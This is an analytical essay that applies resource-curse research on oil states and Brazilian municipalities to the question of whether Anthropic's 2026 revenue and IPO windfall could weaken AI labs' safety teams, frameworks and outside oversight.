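# Does a sudden rush of revenue weaken the safety institutions of AI companies?

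## The resource curse and the claim about AI companies

The resource curse is the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse government or slower growth than comparable countries. Scholars have mostly studied it in states that depend on petroleum exports, but writers on artificial intelligence have more recently applied the idea to AI companies, a few of which have seen their income multiply within a year or two. These writers worry that a rush of money weakens the checks that the companies have set up on their own conduct, such as safety teams, published rules and outside reviewers, as it seems to have weakened the checks on rulers in many oil states. Nearly all the evidence comes from states, with some from ordinary firms and very little from AI companies themselves.

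### Where the idea came from

People were suspicious of easy wealth long before the term "resource curse" existed. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces this suspicion to Machiavelli, Bodin and Montesquieu, who thought that rich endowments made people lazy and short-sighted. David Ricardo, who helped develop the modern idea of rent (income above what it takes to keep a resource or business in production), observed that Spain and Portugal owned the gold and silver mines but were still among the poorest countries in Europe. In the 1950s, however, most development economists tended to see copper or oil exports as an advantage for poor countries, which had surplus workers but too little capital.

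The price of crude oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, during the first oil shock, and exporting countries made ambitious plans. Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, told the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl that Americans would soon drive cars built in Venezuelan factories. *The Perils of the Petro-State* (Karl 1999) found that, twenty-five years after the first boom, real income per person in Venezuela, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia had fallen to levels not seen since the 1960s.

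The economic geographer Richard Auty put the phrase "resource curse" into print in 1993, in *Sustaining Development in Mineral Economies*. He looked at six ore exporters (Peru, Bolivia, Chile, Jamaica, Zambia and Papua New Guinea) and stressed the danger of "Dutch disease", in which a mining boom makes a country's farms and factories less competitive. According to the literature review in Chatham House's *The Resource Curse Revisited* (2015), he wrote a year later that the curse was "not an iron law" but a strong recurrent tendency.

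Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, tested the pattern from the case studies statistically. They compared countries' resource exports as a share of GDP at the start of the 1970s with their growth over the next two decades. In an extended version, Sachs and Warner (1997) estimated that a country with an export share 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in their sample) grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. Their lowest estimate was about 0.6 points. The pattern held when they controlled for investment, openness to trade and the rule of law.

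Controlling for the rule of law excludes much of any harm that resource money does through bad institutions, so the result is about growth and is of limited use here. Karl's book has had the most influence on the separate question of whether the money makes government worse.

Karl, in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), asked why Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, which had little in common apart from oil, had similarly disappointing results after two booms. Karl argued that a state that lives on oil money becomes good at handing it out and neglects the institutions it would need to raise taxes and plan. Ross (1999), who reviewed the book in *The Political Economy of the Resource Curse*, found the case studies convincing only in showing that governments with a windfall try to do too much too soon and overstretch their own administration. Ross was less persuaded by the rest, because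 Karl had combined so many overlapping arguments that a reader could hardly tell what would count against them. Karl had also noted in passing that the booms of the 1970s barely affected the non-oil taxes of the major exporters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that oil weakens a state's power to tax.

After hundreds of studies, the best-supported part of the resource curse concerns petroleum. Ross's 2013 review found robust evidence for petroleum, which seems to keep authoritarian governments in office longer, increase some kinds of corruption and help start civil conflicts in poorer countries. The evidence for most other minerals was thin. Researchers disagreed about the mechanism, and a minority thought the whole effect was an illusion. An analogy with AI companies therefore relies on a finding about one commodity that is strongest in one kind of state and whose causes are still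 disputed.

### Weaker checks, shorter horizons, concentrated power

The usual explanation is that oil money weakens checks on rulers because they don't have to bargain with their subjects to get it. *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (Karl 2007) contrasts oil states with early modern Europe, where rulers needed taxes to pay for wars and their subjects resisted. The rulers gradually learned that collecting taxes by consent cost less than collecting them by force, and in return for consent they accepted some oversight of how they raised and spent the money. A ruler with oil doesn't need that consent. Political scientists call such a government a rentier state, one that lives on rents from abroad instead of taxes at home. Karl argues that it lacks information, monitoring and participation. Information is missing because no tax officials are learning how the economy works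 and citizens cannot judge what the government spends. Monitoring is missing because power sits with the executive, and participation because people who pay no tax have less reason to watch where the money goes.

Ross's 2013 review also mentions a more direct route, which is closer to the worry about AI companies. Windfalls may lead politicians to dismantle the institutions that govern how a country allocates and uses its resources, because those institutions limit their access to the money. This differs from institutions decaying for lack of taxpayers.

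Booms also shorten governments' horizons, for a less obvious reason. Oil prices swing, and a government that cannot predict next year's income has trouble planning for the next ten years. Karl argues that governments throw money at problems during a boom and otherwise put off hard choices until the next one. They also lose the ability to refuse requests for money. In 1979 Venezuela's finance minister, Hector Hurtado, asked Karl how anyone could tell a powerful person that there was no money when that person knew the country had oil. In 1999 Ross found little evidence for the older view that booms intoxicate officials. The officials in the careful case studies understood the dangers of a boom quite well. Political pressure shortened their horizons, so warning them about the danger would not have been enough.

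Power concentrates partly because of how oil reaches the market. A foreign company wants one partner who can sign a contract, and a ruler wants to be that partner. The rent goes to the central government, which decides who gets a share, and Karl claims that money flowing into a concentrated structure concentrates it further. In some formal models, rents also make office more valuable, so whoever holds it spends more to keep it.

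### What a windfall could weaken inside an AI company

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Instead of courts or a parliament, they may have safety institutions, which are standing bodies, rules or rights that can slow, alter or expose a risky decision.

| Kind | What it does | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
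| Safety team | Tests models and advises on, or blocks, their release | Staff who can hold back a launch until the tests are finished |
| Safety framework | Sets out which tests and safeguards apply as models grow more capable | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Oversight body | Reviews major decisions from some distance | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Outside evaluator | Checks a model without working for the company's managers | An independent group that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack |
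| Right to speak | Lets staff report a danger | A rule protecting an employee who warns a regulator |

These institutions are much stronger at some companies than at others. *Lab Safety Culture*, an online overview, lists twelve companies with published safety policies but describes the authority of safety teams as variable. The frameworks themselves look more alike. According to the blog essay *Two Anthropics*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share structural features with Anthropic's policy, although this may be due to similar regulatory pressure rather than imitation.

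Most of these checks also depend on the company they restrain, a weakness that a constitutional court does not share. The company pays its safety team, usually wrote its own safety framework and can revise it, and controls outside evaluators' access to the model. The people who would gain from loosening a check can therefore often do so without winning an election or defying a judge. This is a reason to take the comparison with oil states seriously, but it does not show that anyone has used this power, or that money was the reason.

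Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that the company struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, according to *Two Anthropics*. The essay argues that Anthropic has to stay competitive in a technology it considers dangerous if it wants rivals to copy its safety practices, but that rivals have less reason to copy a company that is beating them to contracts. This argument concerns commercial success in general, and a company that is short of cash can feel the same pressure, perhaps more strongly.

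### The intelligence curse and the compute curse

Two existing arguments carry the resource curse over to AI by name, and neither is about safety institutions inside labs.

The "intelligence curse", an argument from 2025, applies the idea of the rentier state to AI. Governments build schools and firms pay good wages partly because they profit from productive people. If AI can do the work instead, that motive disappears. Governments and firms that live on income from AI may then neglect the public, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. The labs would be the new rentiers, selling machine labour. The harm would be to ordinary people's livelihoods and bargaining power, and most of it would come after AI has replaced human labour on a large scale.

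Proponents of the intelligence curse discuss the labs' own rules in only one example. OpenAI had limited how much profit it could keep so that the world would share in the gains from very advanced AI, and proponents cite its move to lift those limits as a sign that labs want to capture rents. They do not compare OpenAI's checks before and after its income rose, or compare OpenAI with a lab whose income stayed flat. The intelligence curse could be right or wrong regardless of whether safety teams keep their powers.

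The "compute curse", from 2026, extends the idea of Dutch disease to the effect of abundant computing power on research. Training a bigger model brings quick, visible results, so it draws money and talented people away from slower work, including careful engineering and research on how models function internally. The author presents the idea as speculation and concedes that scarcer computing power might simply have meant less progress of every kind. Computing power also isn't a lucky find like an oil field, since people have to invest in making it, though the author suspects that its growth was hard to avoid.

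This kind of crowding out could well affect safety research, and a lab with more revenue can buy more computing power. But the compute curse would also occur in a university with no revenue. It also leaves open who can delay a release and whether that person's authority changes when sales rise sharply.

### A version of the claim that could fail

Ross complained in 1999 that political scientists had produced scores of explanations for the resource curse but rarely tested them, which left the theories with "nebulous variables" and "fuzzy causal mechanisms". A loose claim that money corrupts AI labs would have the same defect, because almost any event at a lab could illustrate it. A stricter version is that an AI company's safety institutions lose independence, resources, authority or visibility after a windfall, and that they lose more when the windfall is larger and when they were weaker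 beforehand.

A windfall here means a large and fast rise in an organization's available money, beyond what it had planned for. A lab that forecast a tenfold rise in sales, hired for it and got it has grown very fast but has not had much of a windfall.

A safety team loses independence if it starts reporting to the manager whose product it tests. It loses resources if its staff, budget or computing power no longer keep up with the models it has to check, even if its headcount grows. A framework loses authority if the company changes a required halt to a recommended one. Outsiders lose visibility if a company stops publishing test results that it used to publish. A loss counts as erosion only if it lasts and nothing equivalent replaces what was lost. A company that closes a team but gives another team the same staff, powers and access has only reorganized.

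Stated this way, the claim can be tested. Evidence against it would include labs with very large windfalls keeping or strengthening their safety institutions, labs without windfalls losing just as much over the same years, or losses that came before the money. The part about windfalls doing more harm where institutions are already weak rests on research on states, where several economists have argued that a boom does most harm when institutions already reward seizing wealth over producing it. If labs with strong trusts and binding rules fared no better than labs with neither, that part would be wrong even if the rest of the claim were right.

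Two differences between oil and AI make the test harder. First, oil income consists largely of rent, while a lab's revenue may go mostly on the computing power and staff needed to earn it, leaving less money free of anyone's control. The second difference is the direction of bias. Ross (2015) pointed out that badly governed countries attract less oil exploration and so tend to produce less oil. This makes a curse harder to detect, so the evidence for one is stronger than it looks. In AI the bias could easily run the other way, because a lab with weak checks may release products sooner and earn more as a result. Its revenue and weak checks would then appear together even if the money had done no damage.

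There are also only a few frontier labs, whereas Sachs and Warner had 95 countries to plot on a graph. With so few labs, no regression will settle the question, so much depends on dates, documents and the order of the analysis. The first step is to establish the size and timing of each windfall, because otherwise we can't tell which changes came after it. The next is to compare the labs with governments and ordinary firms, which shows what kind of damage to look for. Then each of the labs' own institutions needs to be examined for gains as well as losses. For any loss, we need to consider whether something else could have caused it, such as competition, political pressure, new leadership or a sincere change of mind about the risks. Choosing safeguards comes last because the choice depends on the cause. For example, setting money aside for safety won't help a team that has plenty of money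 but no authority.

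## Measuring the windfall

News reports often conflate four kinds of money at an AI company: revenue from customers, capital from investors, the fluctuating paper value of shares held by staff and founders, and expected future income, against which the company can borrow and sign contracts. A company can have plenty of one kind and too little of another, so a trillion-dollar valuation is a poor guide to the pressure on its safety institutions.

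Anthropic is the lab whose revenue is easiest to measure, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires, came out on October 26, and an amendment with third-quarter results followed a week later.

### Anthropic's revenue and cash

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from July to September 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion it took in during the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its costs also rose quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also gives half-year totals, from which the first-quarter figures below are calculated by subtraction.

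| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The recorded liability for these notes grew because investors valued the company more highly.

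Higher revenue can weaken or strengthen safety work. Through the opportunity-cost effect, each hour that staff spend on safety instead of production costs more when the product becomes more valuable. Anthropic's sales came to about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, up from roughly $106 million a week a year earlier. Holding back one new model would lose only part of that revenue, since customers would keep using the old ones, but a delay clearly costs more than it did. Through the financing effect, a company with plenty of cash can pay for safety work that it couldn't previously afford.

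Most of Anthropic's cash has come from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Customers, by comparison, paid $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Nolan's higher figure of $146.6 billion, for the end of September, includes a credit line as well as cash and short-term investments.

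Of all the money a lab receives, capital could most easily pay for more safety work, because the lab already has it and doesn't need to release anything to get it. A lab with over $100 billion in the bank cannot plausibly blame a lack of money if its safety team is short of staff. But investors can attach conditions that bring back some of the pressure to sell. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

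### The listing and the wealth of staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the public sale raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. The banks that ran the listing then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, the largest ever, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, since the prospectus allowed them to sell alongside the company.

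Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On November 24, the fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91, below the offer price and about 16% below the first day's close.

Some comparisons make this fall look much larger. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day and close to $1 trillion later. The higher figure appears to include shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, and the lower one only existing shares. On November 20, Reuters gave a value of $1.6 trillion with the unissued shares and $1.2 trillion without them. Comparing share prices avoids this problem because the price is the same whichever shares are counted.

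These valuations are not money Anthropic can spend, but they affect the people who work there. Its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion around the time of the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, although early hires hold much more than recent ones. The seven founders held about $99 billion at the last private price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of it, but they can withdraw the pledge.

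An employee with $44 million in shares loses $4.4 million if delaying a model cuts the share price by 10%, which is a strong personal reason not to ask for the delay. But the same employee can afford to resign and speak publicly about a danger. Paper wealth could therefore weaken or strengthen the checks inside a lab, and we can't tell which from the size of the sum.

### Commitments against future income

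Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment that supply it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the total down:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including the $69.8 billion.
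- Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.
- Anthropic could still cancel contracts worth about $213.8 billion of the total, or they depend on conditions that nobody has met yet.

Some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the computers idle. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

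Anthropic's customers have committed to pay much less than it has committed to spend. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that most customers pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. It has therefore committed to spend more than $80 for every dollar that customers have committed to pay, although the two figures date from a few months apart. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

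Expected income could put more pressure on safety work than cash a company already has. Spare cash lets a company wait for a test to finish, but a company that has already promised next year's income to its suppliers has to keep selling, whatever the test finds.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is still private and has put off its own listing, so its figures come from leaks and statements by executives. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays reports of a $13.5 billion operating loss in the same quarter and of difficulty closing a $20 billion funding round. A month earlier, Deutscher (2026) had written in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*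 that the company had reportedly raised $11 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result, same quarter | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of $13.5 billion |
| Money raised in November 2026 | $93.5 billion in the public sale | $11 billion |
| Valuation in November 2026 | about $1.6 trillion on the wider count | $1.25 trillion |

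OpenAI prefers to quote annualized revenue, which stood at $50 billion at the end of November. That is more than four times its quarterly revenue, because the company adds a year's projected usage to its subscription income. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the annualized figure was cut from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting. Because the annualized figure depends so much on the method, quarterly revenue is a better basis for comparing the two labs.

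However, the annualized figure does show a change of direction. It hardly moved between the end of September and the end of November, and one of Landymore's sources said it was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. Unverified projections in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) show the company spending $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI's safety institutions weakened in late 2026, a shortage of money would be a more plausible cause than a windfall.

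A windfall is harder to measure at Google DeepMind because it is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind has no share price or funding rounds of its own, and Alphabet does not report DeepMind's revenue separately. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and its managers set DeepMind's budget, so a rush of AI revenue would reach DeepMind only indirectly. Alphabet also profits when DeepMind's rival Anthropic does well, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud computing service. DeepMind may be a useful comparison because it competes in the same market as the other labs, but its budget depends much less on its own sales.

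### Whether earned money can be a windfall

An obvious objection to comparing Anthropic's revenue to an oil windfall is that the company had to earn it by building something customers preferred to its rivals' products. *Compute Curse* attributes much of the harm from oil to the wealth being unearned, which weakens the link between effort and reward. The essay answers this objection for computing power by arguing that its growth was hard to avoid, but that answer doesn't apply to Anthropic's revenue, because nothing made it inevitable that this particular company would sell so much.

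The objection is strong against the idea that easy money frees those in power from needing anyone's consent, since Anthropic needs its customers' consent every month. But customers mostly bargain over price and quality. A bank that buys help with its software will notice if the code fails, but it has much less reason to ask whether Anthropic cut short a test of whether the model could help make a biological weapon.

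A second objection is that Anthropic has hardly any rent left after paying its costs. It made an operating loss in two of the three quarters of 2026. The strength of this objection depends on how we count the cost of developing new models. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. If a lab must keep developing models or lose its customers to rivals, the $9.7 billion was a necessary cost and little rent remained. But if Anthropic's managers could have developed models more slowly, they had discretion over more than half of the revenue.

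Anthropic leans towards the first view. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. But managers still decide how to divide the computing power, and safety researchers need some of it. Money can change their decision even if none is left at the end of the quarter.

The best reply to both objections is that speed and surprise matter more than whether anyone deserved the money. Hiring evaluators, writing rules and learning which warnings to take seriously all take time. If sales grow twelvefold in a year, the checks may fall behind even if the company earned its income honestly. The research on states offers some support. The part of Karl's case that Ross found convincing was that governments with a windfall try to do too much too soon, which requires only that a lot of money arrive quickly.

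It is less clear how much of Anthropic's growth was a surprise. The company had projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. Profit beat the projection by 74%, but revenue beat it by only 6%, so over a single quarter the company roughly anticipated its revenue.

Anthropic may not have foreseen its revenue growth a year ahead. Customers who were already buying from it a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, and few companies would budget for that. The $5.0 billion for short-term computing power also suggests that the demand was unexpected, because a company that had foreseen it would have had good reason to sign cheaper contracts sooner. However, suppliers may have had no computing power to sell then, and only Anthropic's internal budget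 from 2025 could show what it expected. On the present evidence, Anthropic has probably had a windfall in revenue as well as a very large one in capital, while OpenAI's recent revenue has fallen short of its plans.

### The presource curse

An oil discovery can cause problems for a country before any oil money arrives. Production usually starts more than five years after a discovery, but the news alone can change what a government spends and what its citizens expect. *Evidence for a Presource Curse* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017) tested whether economic growth suffers between discovery and production.

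Cust and Mihalyi estimated how fast each country should have grown from the five-year forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes every autumn. If the IMF predicted growth of 5.1% a year and the country grew by 4.7%, the shortfall was 0.4 percentage points. They calculated this gap for 185 countries from 1990 onwards. They then compared the gaps that followed a giant discovery, meaning a field of at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas, with gaps in the same country at other times. They also allowed for events that affected every country in a given year. Governments can choose whether to explore, but they can't choose the year in which they find oil, so the timing is somewhat random.

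Cust and Mihalyi found that after a giant discovery, growth fell short of the forecast by an average of 0.83 percentage points a year. For the very largest fields the gap was 1.77 points, although that estimate is less certain. In countries with weak checks on the executive, the gap was 1.35 points and growth itself fell by about 0.8 points, so overoptimistic forecasts cannot explain the whole gap. Countries with strong checks had no significant shortfall.

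The result for strong and weak institutions fits the idea that a windfall does most damage where checks are already poor, but it depends partly on how the researchers divided the countries. They split the countries at the middle of a seven-point scale, using scores from 1980, which later oil money could not have affected. When they instead let the effect vary along the whole scale, they could not distinguish the influence of institutions from zero.

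Growth can fall short of what people expect from a windfall, as it did in Mozambique. The country found large gas fields in 2009 and 2010, when its economy was growing at about 6.5% a year. The IMF predicted average growth of 7.8% for 2012 to 2016, but by the end of that period growth had dropped to 3.3%. Finance & Development (2017), the IMF's magazine, attributes the drop to huge debts that the government had kept out of its budget, which led the IMF to suspend its support.

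Cust and Mihalyi discuss borrowing as one possible explanation of the wider pattern, but their main estimates measure growth. They don't measure debt or whether checks on governments weakened. Evidence on those checks comes from a study they cite by Frynas and colleagues. It found that the hope of a big discovery led to pressure for more spending and to worse governance in São Tomé and Príncipe and in Madagascar, although neither country had made a major find.

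Anthropic's computing contracts resemble this in some ways. The company has promised to pay far more than it currently earns, and has also borrowed. Rijo describes $42 billion in notes from the chip company Broadcom that cover the rent on chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. At that rate a debt doubles in about eight years. If income grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the company will still owe most of this money, just as Mozambique still owed its lenders when the gas revenue was late.

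Unlike Mozambique, which had no gas revenue when it borrowed, Anthropic already has $17 billion a quarter in sales. The computing power it buys also helps produce the income that pays for it, unlike a government's spending on fuel subsidies or salaries. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, and its cash and credit at the end of September would have covered the next year's payments twice over, even before the listing.

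The likeness could become closer after 2027. The payments due in the twelve months from September 2026 are about equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless Anthropic cancels some of the contracts, the payments from then until the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, far more than it earns now. Anthropic expects its growth to slow. If it slows too much, each month that a safety team holds back a new model will be a month of large bills without the extra sales that were supposed to pay them. The pressure to release would then come from a shortfall in expected revenue.

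## What windfalls do to checks on governments

Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways a windfall could weaken the people and institutions that watch those in power. They have tested some of these ideas on Brazilian towns, which receive much of their public money under fixed formulas and whose mayors have little influence over the amount.

### Why waste is harder to see in a bigger budget

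Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, model a mayor who can spend public money on services or take some of it. Their central equation is

g = θ(τ − r)

where τ is the town's budget, r is the money the mayor diverts, θ is the mayor's competence and g is the value of the services that voters receive. A competent mayor gets more out of each unit of money. Voters know the size of the budget and see the services, but they can't see r, and nobody knows θ in advance. When services are poor, voters can't tell whether the mayor is stealing or is simply bad at the job.

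Suppose a mayor with a competence of 1 diverts 10 from a budget of 100. Services are worth 90 instead of 100, so voters who expected no theft would put the mayor's competence at 0.9. If the budget is 1,000, the same theft leaves services worth 990, and voters would put the mayor's competence at 0.99. The mayor would have to take 100 to look as bad as before.

In the full model, voters expect mayors with more money to steal more, so mayors don't fool them on average. But each extra unit stolen still harms a mayor's reputation less when the budget is large, so mayors take more. Voters put up with it because they care only about how competent the next term's mayor will be.

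A windfall therefore weakens any overseer who judges officials by results. It protects officials less from an overseer who examines their conduct directly. In the model, the chance that an auditor catches the mayor depends on how much money is missing, so a theft of 10 is as easy to catch in a large budget as in a small one.

But better information would not solve the whole problem. Brollo and colleagues point out that older models by Robert Barro and John Ferejohn lead to a similar conclusion even if voters see everything. In those models, voters' only threat is to remove the mayor at the next election. A larger budget makes it more tempting to steal now and lose office, so voters have to tolerate more abuse.

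A bigger budget may also change who runs for office. Brollo and colleagues assume that educated people lose more if an auditor catches them stealing, because they have better careers to go back to. The chance to steal therefore attracts less able candidates more strongly. A mayor who faces weak opponents can take more and still win, so the model predicts that corruption and re-election rates will rise together.

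### The test at population thresholds

Brollo and colleagues compared Brazilian towns just above and just below the population thresholds that determine their federal transfers, which provide about 40% of smaller towns' revenue. A town of 10,188 people has a coefficient of 0.6 in the formula, and a town of 10,189 has 0.8, so one more resident brings in a third more money. Towns on either side of a threshold should otherwise be much alike, whereas comparing rich towns with poor ones would prove little because corrupt mayors may be better at getting grants.

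Brollo and colleagues compared such towns at seven thresholds. Some towns received more or less than the formula prescribed, partly because earlier laws had frozen their shares, so the researchers used the prescribed amounts to isolate funding differences due to the formula alone.

The figures on corruption come from a federal programme that began in 2003. The government chose towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how the towns had used federal money. The broad measure of corruption includes irregularities that might only be bad administration, such as expenses without receipts. The severe measure covers fraud, favouritism, inflated invoices and serious contract rigging.

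| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of 10% more transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found corruption, broad measure | 79% | up 4.7 percentage points |
| Auditors found severe corruption | 46% | up 7.3 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | down 2.7 points |
| Mayors re-elected, among those who ran again | 59% | up 4 points |

Auditors mostly examined projects paid for by other federal grants, so the extra corruption extended beyond the extra money, and conduct seems to have worsened across the whole budget.

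Brollo and colleagues also tested whether voters punished corruption less in towns with more money. Because of the lottery, some audit reports came out before an election and others after it, so the researchers could compare corrupt mayors whose reports were already out with those whose reports were still to come. Exposure before the election made re-election less likely, but the penalty was smaller where transfers were larger. An increase of one standard deviation in transfers reduced the penalty by about 40% on one measure of severe corruption and about 17% on another. The results for the broad measure of corruption were too imprecise to show a difference.

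The evidence that windfalls bring weaker challengers is less secure. When Brollo and colleagues took the challengers' education into account, the estimated effect on corruption hardly changed, which suggests that most of the effect came from temptation. They also found no conclusive effect on the education of the mayors who won. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied oil royalties in Brazil and found no change in the education or occupations of the mayors' strongest rivals. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* also reports no decline in the pool of candidates. But Baragwanath Vogel, in *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption*, uses a formal model to argue that oil money draws worse candidates into politics.

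The thresholds make this some of the best evidence that a windfall causes misconduct, but it comes from places where misconduct was already normal. Brollo and colleagues warn that the same money might do less harm in a society with a long tradition of good government. They also cite earlier work by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger transfers under the same formula raised spending on schools and improved literacy.

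### Missing money in the oil towns

Brazil's offshore oil royalties provide a separate test. Towns receive the money because of where they lie on the coast, and the rigs, which are far out at sea, bring almost no business to most of them. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the money without the other changes that an oil industry brings.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. For each extra real of oil revenue, local governments reported spending about 18 centavos on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. Caselli and Michaels then checked census data and administrative records for the results of this spending.

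The researchers found very few improvements. Rubbish collection improved, but the length of paved roads and the share of people living outside slums were, if anything, lower. A million reais of extra revenue in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms by 2005, although this gain disappeared when the researchers measured changes over time instead of levels. Average household income did not rise detectably. The poorest fifth of households gained about ten centavos for each extra real their local government received.

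Caselli and Michaels call the gap "missing money" and think mayors and their associates took much of it or used it to stay in office. Their evidence for this is circumstantial. In 2008, for example, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the country's largest oil-producing municipality, faced accusations of diverting about $140 million. Slow construction could explain some of the gap, but hiring a teacher or sending a welfare payment doesn't take years, and the oil money had been arriving for some time. The small number of oil areas is a more serious weakness, because without the two richest, the estimates stay similar but become far less certain.

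Residents may not have known how much oil money there was to lose. In a 2004 survey in Campos, 66% of respondents underestimated the municipality's monthly oil income. Voters in Brollo's model know the size of the budget. If real voters don't, a mayor can hide even more, which is one reason to make governments disclose oil payments.

### Patronage and the value of staying in office

A mayor can also use a windfall to build support without stealing anything. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) models a politician who controls a country's oil and faces an election. The politician decides how much oil to extract now and how much to leave, and can keep the income or spend it on public jobs for supporters.

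Politicians in this model extract too much oil too soon, because oil left in the ground is worth something to them only if they are still in power. A politician with an even chance of losing the next election values a barrel saved until afterward at only half its worth. The country would benefit from that barrel whoever won, so extracting it too early leaves the country worse off.

Jobs work better than promises of cash because voters can believe in them. A politician has no reason to pay people for their votes once the election is over. But an incumbent can hand out jobs beforehand, and supporters expect to keep them because dismissing people is costly. The jobs waste labour. In the simplest version of the model, a public employee produces nothing but would have been productive in a private firm.

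A lasting boom then makes office more valuable, so the incumbent hands out more jobs and wastes more labour. The extra jobs also make the incumbent more likely to win re-election, and a politician who expects to stay in power has more reason to save oil for later. As a result, oil extraction is better planned even as the rest of the economy gets worse.

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's result in *Political foundations of the resource curse* complicates the idea that windfalls shorten leaders' horizons. Their result is for a boom that lasts, whereas Karl's argument that booms discourage planning was largely about oil income that rises and falls unpredictably. Money that makes leaders secure may make them more patient, but that security can itself be a problem because it comes from weakening the threat of removal. In a follow-up, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier acknowledged an error in the published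 version of the model and showed that a considerably simpler one gives the same results.

Some evidence from Brazil supports the patronage story. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that oil towns hired many more municipal employees but did not significantly improve education or health services. Their mayors had a large advantage at the first election after the boom, but it later disappeared. Voters may therefore eventually stop rewarding mayors for a windfall, although Bhavnani and colleagues did not find that the effect faded in towns with weak institutions.

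### The voracity effect

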